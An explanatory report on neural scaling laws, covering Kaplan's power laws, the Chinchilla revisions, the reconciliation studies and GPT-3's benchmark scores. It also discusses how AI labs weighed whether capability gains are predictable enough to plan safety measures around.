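# Scaling laws, emergent abilities and the predictability of AI capabilities: how AI labs read the evidence, 2020 to 2022

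## Why AI labs wanted to know whether progress was predictable

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates how well a language model predicts text to the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and the computing power used to train it all grow. Over the next two years, researchers also found skills that appeared suddenly. Small models almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest usually did, and the change came within a fairly narrow range of sizes. By 2022 researchers were calling such skills emergent abilities. Both findings mattered to the companies that trained the biggest models, because the smooth curve helped them justify the cost of a larger model, while the sudden skills raised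 the worry that a dangerous skill might appear without warning.

Much of this work came from four organisations. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, trained the GPT series of models. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's account of what developers could and could not forecast, shares five of the scaling-law paper's ten authors. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, trained a large model called Gopher. Google also built language models in a separate research division, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

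### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program runs real text through the model, checks how much probability went to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that probability higher. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The model learns rules of grammar and facts such as the names of capital cities, to the extent that it does, because they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

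Loss scores that guessing by averaging a penalty over many tokens. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, measured in units called nats. If a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.25 it would be 1.39, at 0.01 it would be 4.61, and at complete certainty it would be zero. A model that gave 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 to the right answers at three successive tokens would have an average loss of 2.23 nats, about the same as if it had chosen blindly among nine equally likely tokens each time. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would score 10.8. No model reaches zero on real text, because even a perfect reader cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. Researchers measure the loss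 on text that they held back from training, so that a model cannot score well from memory.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it as six operations per parameter per token. Two are a multiplication and an addition as the model processes the text, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and their full dataset had about 23 billion tokens, so one pass through the data would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion operations, or about 2 × 10²⁰. Because compute increases with both model size and the amount of training text, it became the usual shorthand for scale.

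Labs now follow next-token training with extensive further training on particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report on AI safety, efforts to improve models increasingly focus on this later training. In 2020, models got most of their abilities from the next-token stage, which is partly why its loss seemed the natural thing to track.

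### Learning safety from today's models

The plainer motive for wanting a forecast was financial, because a large training run is expensive and the developer pays before seeing the result. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, and that a reliable curve makes building models less a matter of trial and error and more like engineering. A developer can work out how much it will cost to reach a given loss and compare that with what it is worth. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company became convinced of the value of scale in about 2017, when several projects had shown consistent returns to scale and OpenAI sought far more compute than it had planned on.

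Labs also had a safety reason for wanting to know whether progress was predictable. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. On that view, a lab could learn little from existing models and could only practice for that moment, which is the reason OpenAI gives for not releasing GPT-2 at first. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

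That conclusion assumes that capabilities grow gradually enough for labs to learn safety lessons from weaker systems in time to use them on stronger ones. Suppose a lab finds that its model will sometimes help write malicious software, and builds a filter to stop it. If the next model is a slightly better programmer, the filter will probably still catch most cases, and the lab can patch it to catch the rest. If the next model can break into a company's network unaided, that is a different problem from the one the filter was built to solve.

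Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the most careful version of the premise, which it calls "approximate continuity". It assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. Some surprises are acceptable, as long as no model goes from almost always failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Surprises must also be rare enough that the lab can mount an emergency response, and each must be confined to a narrow skill, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit the system at real work.

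The case for expecting smooth progress rests partly on how large research efforts work. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into pieces. If progress needs all the pieces, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the pieces can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and the jumps tend to average out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also cites a historical search by Katja Grace and colleagues, who found several inventions that advanced some measure of progress by more than a century's worth of earlier gains at once, but too few to make such a jump in AI likely. The argument seems decent for broad averages of ability but much weaker for any single skill, and a single skill may be enough to do harm.

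Critics doubt that the premise is clear enough to test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* describes the company's messaging about pace as confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a sharper complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. If he is right, even continuous progress could surprise a lab.

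The dispute in that title is over takeoff, the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, lists this definition alongside an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reserves "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days.

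Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fairly fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. It counts as slow because weaker AI would already be changing the economy, and its failures would be visible, before the strongest systems arrived. The forecaster Tom Davidson modelled a path of this sort, on which AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

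### Smooth, forecastable, datable

People arguing about continuity often conflate three claims: that a quantity changes smoothly, that people can forecast its value, and that they can forecast when it will reach that value.

An S-curve is smooth but can still be hard to forecast. Two technologies might each start with about one unit in use and nearly double every year, one with a ceiling of 100 units and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After two years they would stand at 3.9 and 4.0, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. After ten years they would stand at 91 and 506. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that this problem is general. S-curves fit past data impressively but forecast badly unless the data already run from before the bend to after it, because the early growth contains little information about what will eventually slow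 it. A test score has a known ceiling of 100 per cent, but a forecaster may not know the point at which the score will start to climb.

A loss curve is easier to extrapolate. If loss starts at 4.0 nats and falls by 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, three fairly cheap training runs would give losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24, and anyone could work out that the next should give about 2.92. On logarithmic axes these points form a straight line. The line may not stay straight past the last measurement, but extending it gives a specific prediction. Abrupt changes can be predictable too. Water in a kettle turns to steam abruptly, and a cook with a thermometer can say in advance at what temperature it will happen.

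The loss curve relates loss to compute, so predicting when a lab will reach the forecast 3.24 nats also requires predicting when it will have a hundred times the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. If compute only doubled each year, it would take more than six and a half years, though the curve and the forecast loss would stay the same. Better training methods would also change the date.

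Predicted dates are less reliable for vaguer targets. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined estimates of the brain's computing power with forecasts of algorithms, prices and spending to get a median date of 2052 for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Two years later she moved it to 2040, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts. Google DeepMind therefore makes no promises about dates. It assumes that progress is continuous relative to compute, data and effort. If AI systems began to do most AI research, capabilities could leap within months without contradicting this assumption, so it would be little help to a safety team with only human researchers.

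### From compute to decisions

Anyone who hoped to use the scaling curves of 2020 to plan for dangerous AI had to make a chain of inferences. A lab deciding in 2021 whether to train a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one would first estimate the new model's expected loss from a curve fitted to smaller models. This inference had more data behind it than any other in the chain.

The lab must then work out how much lower loss improves a model's usefulness. Ganguli and colleagues observed that lower loss tends to go with better average scores across many downstream tasks (the specific tests researchers give a trained model), though they called the correlation loose. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger nost set out the enthusiasts' reasoning and disagreed with it on this step. nost granted that loss would keep falling, and that a model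 which had mastered every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities, since it would have to be able to continue a textbook on advanced geometry, for instance. But nost doubted that each increase in compute would add enough ability. The curves matter a great deal if one more tenfold increase makes a model noticeably smarter. But if most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small reduction in loss, a hundred such increases might not be enough.

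Even a good forecast of a model's average performance leaves uncertain which particular abilities it will have. Ganguli and colleagues compared the problem to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely changes. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) argues that even a developer who can predict a new model's loss precisely might be unable to name the tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. The difficulty continued after 2022. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's large training runs are still experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

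The lab must then go from predicting particular abilities to predicting dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or deceiving the people who oversee the model. Ganguli and colleagues' examples of sudden gains were in arithmetic, language understanding and programming. They inferred that harmful abilities might arrive in the same way, which is reasonable but rests on analogy. They also pointed out that nobody may notice an ability until a user happens to type the input that brings it out, so a developer can be wrong about what a finished model does, let alone an unbuilt one.

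Decisions come last, and not all of them depend on the whole chain. An investor who wants to know whether a larger model will be worth more only needs to predict average performance, because a product that improves at most things will sell even if nobody foresaw which things. A safety team also needs to know roughly which dangerous ability is coming and how much more scaling will bring it, early enough to build defences. Where the team doesn't know, it has to leave a safety margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that this margin must be wider when gains are less predictable, and that at some point adequate protection would cost more than any developer could pay.

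## How scaling laws predict a model's loss

Forecasts of loss from compute use a power law, a relationship in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. An exponent determines the size of the second factor. If every tenfold increase in data cuts a model's error by 20 per cent, the exponent is about 0.1.

Researchers had found such curves before anyone trained a very large language model. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks at the Chinese company Baidu for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They started with a small part of each dataset, roughly doubled it at each step, and looked for the best model at each size. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Existing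 theory had mostly predicted a much faster fall, with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The power law also had limits. With very little data a model could do hardly better than guess, and with enough data the error would level off at an amount no model could remove.

### Three power laws and a joint equation

Kaplan and colleagues applied the same approach to Transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, and varied model size and compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. This seemed sensible because models of different depths then fell on a single curve,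 but it later turned out to have distorted one of the main results.

For a model with N parameters, trained for long enough on plenty of data, the loss in nats per token was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a large model with only D tokens to learn from, it was

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

And for a compute budget C, spent on a model of the best size for that budget, it was

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

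Here C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning. The first equation gives a loss of 2.74 nats for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion.

The shape of the network had surprisingly little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer model. As loss on the web pages fell, loss on other kinds of text, including Wikipedia and books, stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This suggests that the curves were not specific to one dataset.

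A real training run can be short of parameters and data at once, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The constants differ a little from those above because they come from a new fit. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the loss depends only on model size, while with an unlimited model only the data term remains. If a lab has 22 billion tokens, the equation predicts a loss of 2.37 for a model with a billion parameters, only slightly above the 2.32 it predicts with unlimited data. A model ten times as large would reach 2.12 instead of 1.95, losing much of the benefit of its size. To avoid this penalty, a lab needs about five times as much data for every eightfold increase in model size.

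### Why so flat a curve mattered

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. To halve the loss, a lab would need 2^(1/0.050) times the compute, which is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The curve was still valuable because it was dependable. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of it bending at the largest amounts of compute they tested. Changing a network's shape reduced the loss by a few per cent at most, whereas each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by another 11 per cent.

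An 11 per cent cut in loss is also larger than it sounds, because loss is a logarithm. A fall from 2.5 nats to 2.23 is equivalent to going from choosing at random among about 12 tokens to choosing among about 9. No model can bring the loss to zero, so an 11 per cent cut in the total removes more than 11 per cent of the part that a better model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small step towards the minimum might significantly improve quality, and that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability.

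### Dividing a compute budget

A lab with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of training text as C^0.27. By their estimate, a lab with a hundred times the compute should make its model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

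They reasoned that large models learn more from each token, so a large model whose training stops early can beat a small one that has learned all it can. By their equations, the most efficient run stops when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers typically trained to within about 2 per cent of that level. Stopping earlier reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large and 65 per cent less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

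### Where the equations contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws must fail. If data grows only as C^0.27, a loss limited by data can fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but the compute law has the loss falling as C^−0.050. The two curves eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows. The researchers put the crossing near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a model of 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens of text and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

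They also tentatively suggested that the crossing may mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would roughly estimate the entropy of language, which is the average loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, one that assigned the true probability to every next token. This entropy is above zero, but a pure power law heads towards zero, so the curve has to level off somewhere.

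Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put a floor into the equation:

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x can be parameters, compute or data. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the rest, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This form fitted images, video, pictures paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Models with a billion parameters brought the reducible loss close to zero on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The team could not yet estimate the irreducible loss for language, even with data from the largest models of the time.

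They also found that further scaling can still help when the loss is close to its floor. When they retrained their image models to classify photographs, the larger ones kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling. A model can apparently learn a good deal of useful information while its loss falls only slightly.

### Chinchilla and the case for more data

DeepMind trained Gopher with about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, close to the point where the 2020 equations were expected to break down. Like most large models of the time, Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether that was the best use of the compute budget by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

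"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training data. The most direct was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. At each budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest final loss, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. All three were well below the 0.73 reported in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), and they implied that a lab doubling its model size should also roughly double its training data.

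The third method used a new equation:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and training data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A lab gets the lowest loss for its compute when shifting a little more compute between model size and training data no longer helps. If the two exponents are nearly equal, this happens when the second and third terms are about the same size.

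The first published constants for this equation were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained its own model on 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they re-estimated the constants from 240 data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding one exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 made the published fit even worse. The corrected equation has a floor of 1.82 nats and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

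Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its data. The corrected equation shows where the improvement came from:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
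| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, while Chinchilla's two penalties are almost equal. The two models' total losses differ by little more than 1 per cent, but the same equation implies that a model with a good balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

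Faster growth in data also nearly removes the contradiction in the 2020 laws. If data grows as C^0.5, the data-limited loss falls as about C^−0.048, almost parallel to the compute law, so the two curves cross only at much larger amounts of compute. The breakdown near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days probably reflected a wrong split of compute between model size and data more than a limit on what models could learn from text.

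### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it during a run. The OpenAI team had used one long schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the OpenAI setup and got an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for the number of tokens processed per step. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

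- Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token. This left out roughly 10 per cent of the compute for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Every model had the same long warm-up, a period at the start in which the learning rate rises gradually. Small models needed extra data just to get past it, so they seemed hungrier for data than they were. A shorter warm-up for small models gave 0.60.
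- Lowering the learning rate to suit each run, the remedy that the DeepMind explanation implied, only moved the exponent to 0.57.
- Choosing the learning rate and other training settings separately for each model size gave 0.50, even with a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. They used the Chinchilla equation to simulate training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The best model size then appeared to grow with compute with an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. The embeddings' share of parameters falls from large in tiny models to negligible in huge ones, so leaving them out bends the curve at the small end, and a straight line fitted there has the wrong slope.

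*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 review, still gives DeepMind's explanation that the 2020 error came from measurements of unfinished runs. But Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent from measurements taken partway through runs, so using unfinished runs seems to be at most a minor cause of the error.

Pearce and Song also cleared up a difference in how steep the loss curve itself looked. The 2020 fit had no floor. With a floor, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, so halving it takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. The millionfold figure for halving the total loss describes the slope of the old fit, and should not be read as a forecast. Half of 2.3 nats is 1.15, well below the corrected Chinchilla floor, so on that equation no amount of compute would get there. (Floors depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so the comparison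 is rough.)

### How accurate the forecasts are now

With careful training, short extrapolations work well. Porian and colleagues used their fitted laws to choose the size and settings of a model trained with about three times the compute used in their largest earlier measurements. Its loss of 2.943 nats was in line with the predicted trend.

Longer extrapolations are less reliable, and the choice of equation matters more in them. *Skaling: Chinchilla's Exponents Meet Kaplan's Coupling* (2026) combines features of the Chinchilla and Kaplan equations. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla equation accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, but its error was three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The combined equation did only slightly better far outside the range. When the researchers fitted both equations to a sparser selection of runs, the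 Chinchilla equation's error far outside the range was about six times that of the combined equation. A near-perfect fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that an equation will accurately predict the loss of a much larger one.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) find that the Chinchilla equation often fits worse than the alternatives and argue that it has no strong theoretical basis. They prefer to let a small neural network learn the loss surface from the data. This improves accuracy within the range of the measurements, but a curve with no fixed form seems unreliable far outside that range.

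The quality of the small experiments may matter more than the equation fitted to them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings, so a careless search makes them look worse than they are and distorts the fitted line. How the researchers counted parameters made little difference to their forecasts, which is slightly at odds with the 2024 explanations. However, they were mainly testing predictions of loss, and a method can predict loss well but still lead to a poor choice of model size. They also caution that extrapolating the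 loss compounds small errors, even with thorough tuning.

Such errors are easy to underrate because the curve is so flat. If two fits agree on today's model but have exponents of 0.050 and 0.057, their forecasts differ by only about 5 per cent after a thousandfold increase in compute. An error of that size would be excellent in most kinds of forecasting, but on this curve, lowering the loss by that much takes about 2.6 times the compute.

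### Why the loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a theory explaining the scaling laws as their first caveat, because without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Several explanations have appeared since, and one popular group starts from patterns in the data. Word frequencies follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and many are rare. In simple mathematical models of learning, power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss.

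A related idea treats learning as acquiring many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Suppose a model learns them in order of importance, and the k-th skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k². After n skills, the remaining reducible loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so learning ten times as many skills would leave about a tenth as much. The reducible loss therefore follows a power law even though the model learns each skill separately.

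Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the training data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated random paths through it, and trained small Transformers to predict the next point on each path. Neither the network nor the paths contained a power law, but the loss still followed one as the models and datasets grew. They then trained models on increasingly simplified imitations of English, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

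So the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not, though power laws in the data may still help to set the exponents for real language. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a scaling law can summarise what happens without fully explaining why. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents for a new kind of data in advance, or predict from first principles where a curve will bend.

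### What a loss forecast can support

A lab that keeps its data and methods fixed and tunes its small models properly can forecast the loss of a moderately larger model with some confidence. It can also use scaling laws to choose the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a size for a model with Gopher's compute budget, which was almost 200 times their largest fixed compute budget. Chinchilla's results supported their choice, although they had only two large runs to compare.

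A loss forecast applies only to models trained with the same recipe. In 2021, a curve based on models like Gopher would have shown how much more compute could lower the loss for developers who trained in the same way, but a competitor who balanced model size and data better could have reached the same loss with half the compute. The extrapolated loss is therefore not a reliable limit on how well a model can perform with a given amount of compute. Developers also do not always aim for the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that some developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

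The equations also contain no term for any particular skill, so no one could have used the loss curve to predict which MMLU subjects Chinchilla would do worse on than Gopher. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two, and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

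## GPT-3 as a test of the prediction

Kaplan and colleagues could forecast a model's loss, but they did not establish whether lower loss would make the model better at the tasks people care about. They suggested that a smooth loss curve might hide changes in ability, just as the economy's steady growth does not show which technologies produced it.

OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, released in May 2020, provided a test of the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also worked on GPT-3.

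### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

The team trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters and the largest GPT-3 itself. Each processed 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. The network design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Across the series, parameters and compute both rose about 1,400-fold while the amount of text stayed fixed, so differences in scores came almost entirely from size.

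At the time, developers usually got good scores by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning, so the parameters never changed. In the zero-shot setting, a model saw only an instruction or the bare question. In the one-shot setting it also saw one worked example, and in the few-shot setting it typically saw between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens it could read at once. The scores therefore measured what a model had learned from next-token training alone, which was necessary for testing the link between loss and task performance.

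The team thought it plausible that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt would improve strongly with scale, as loss had, but they published no predicted scores.

### The loss curve held

GPT-3's training took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, counting six operations per parameter per token. The compute equation that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller runs gives a loss of 1.76 nats for that budget. Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

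GPT-3's result was a success for the equation, since many people had expected the curve to bend. But GPT-3 used only about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the equation to break down. The straight line also didn't show that OpenAI was using its compute well. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, and two years later DeepMind recommended 20.

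### Scores on tasks

Brown and colleagues summarised the task results by averaging scores on 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rose faster. They cautioned that the average was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. The caution is fair, because the average combines tests where a model can get half the answers right by guessing with tests where guessing gets none right.

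The separate results are more informative. These are few-shot scores, in per cent, on five of the tests:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | QuAC | ANLI, round 1 | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 32.1 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 40.4 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 63.2 | 32.9 | 30.9 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 57.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 0.17 |
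| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 78.1 | 38.2 | 33.5 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 79.1 | 39.9 | 33.1 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 0.44 |

TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the models had to answer from memory, is the clearest success. The score rose with each increase in model size, and GPT-3 beat both an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task (50.1 per cent) and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents for the answer (68.0 per cent). Brown and colleagues suggested that a larger model absorbs more facts. That would explain why the score rose smoothly, since it adds up thousands of separate facts that each have little effect on the total.

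Models with lower loss also did better outside the standard benchmarks. For each model, the team gave about 80 Americans short news articles, some real and some written by the model, and asked which were which. They were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 52 per cent for GPT-3, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy clearly fell as the models got larger, though unevenly.

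Web pages sometimes contain test questions, so GPT-3 may have seen some of the answers during training. The team had tried to remove such overlaps beforehand, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training data, and most scores hardly changed. This check can't rule out that the remaining questions happened to be easier, but memorised answers probably account for little of the overall gain.

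However, there were no GPT-3 models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Up to 13 billion, each model was at most 2.8 times the size of the one before, but the last step was more than 13-fold. If a score rose sharply between those two sizes, the results from these eight models could not show where or how sharply.

### LAMBADA

LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a whole paragraph of context to predict the last word of a passage. Before GPT-3, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues cited it as evidence against scaling in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). Doubling the size of the best model had raised the record score by only 1.5 points, to 68.0 per cent, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

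Brown and colleagues quoted this argument and answered it with GPT-3's scores, 76.2 per cent zero-shot and 86.4 per cent few-shot. The few-shot score was 18 points above the previous record.

The critics were wrong about where scaling would lead, but they estimated the pace of improvement about correctly. The zero-shot score rose from 72.5 to 76.2 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gain of 3.7 points over nearly four doublings. That is about one point per doubling, slower than the rate Bisk and colleagues had complained about. The 13-billion-parameter model had already beaten the previous record, set by a 17-billion-parameter model, so some of GPT-3's advantage must have come from something other than size.

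Much of the rest came from the prompt. A passage alone doesn't show that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a model given only the passage spreads its probability over continuations that are good English but wrong answers. Brown and colleagues rewrote each passage as a sentence with a blank at the end and put completed examples in front of it. With those examples, GPT-3 gained 10 points. The smallest model lost about 20, apparently because it could not infer the pattern and the unfamiliar format made its predictions worse. With a single example, every model did worse than with none.

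Increasing size therefore slowly improved the models' guesses and enabled them to use examples. The benefit from examples was large but erratic. Few-shot accuracy fell by 6 points between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then rose by 21 at the next size. Someone who stopped at 1.3 billion might have concluded that worked examples were not worth pursuing, although zero-shot scores rose smoothly throughout.

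### Where size did not help

Scores on some tests barely improved with scale. In ANLI, a model must decide whether the second of two passages follows from the first, contradicts it, or might be true. Its creators selected questions that language models got wrong. All seven smaller models scored about 33 per cent, the score expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 36.8 on the first of three rounds and about 40 on the third, where the best fine-tuned system scored 48.3. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

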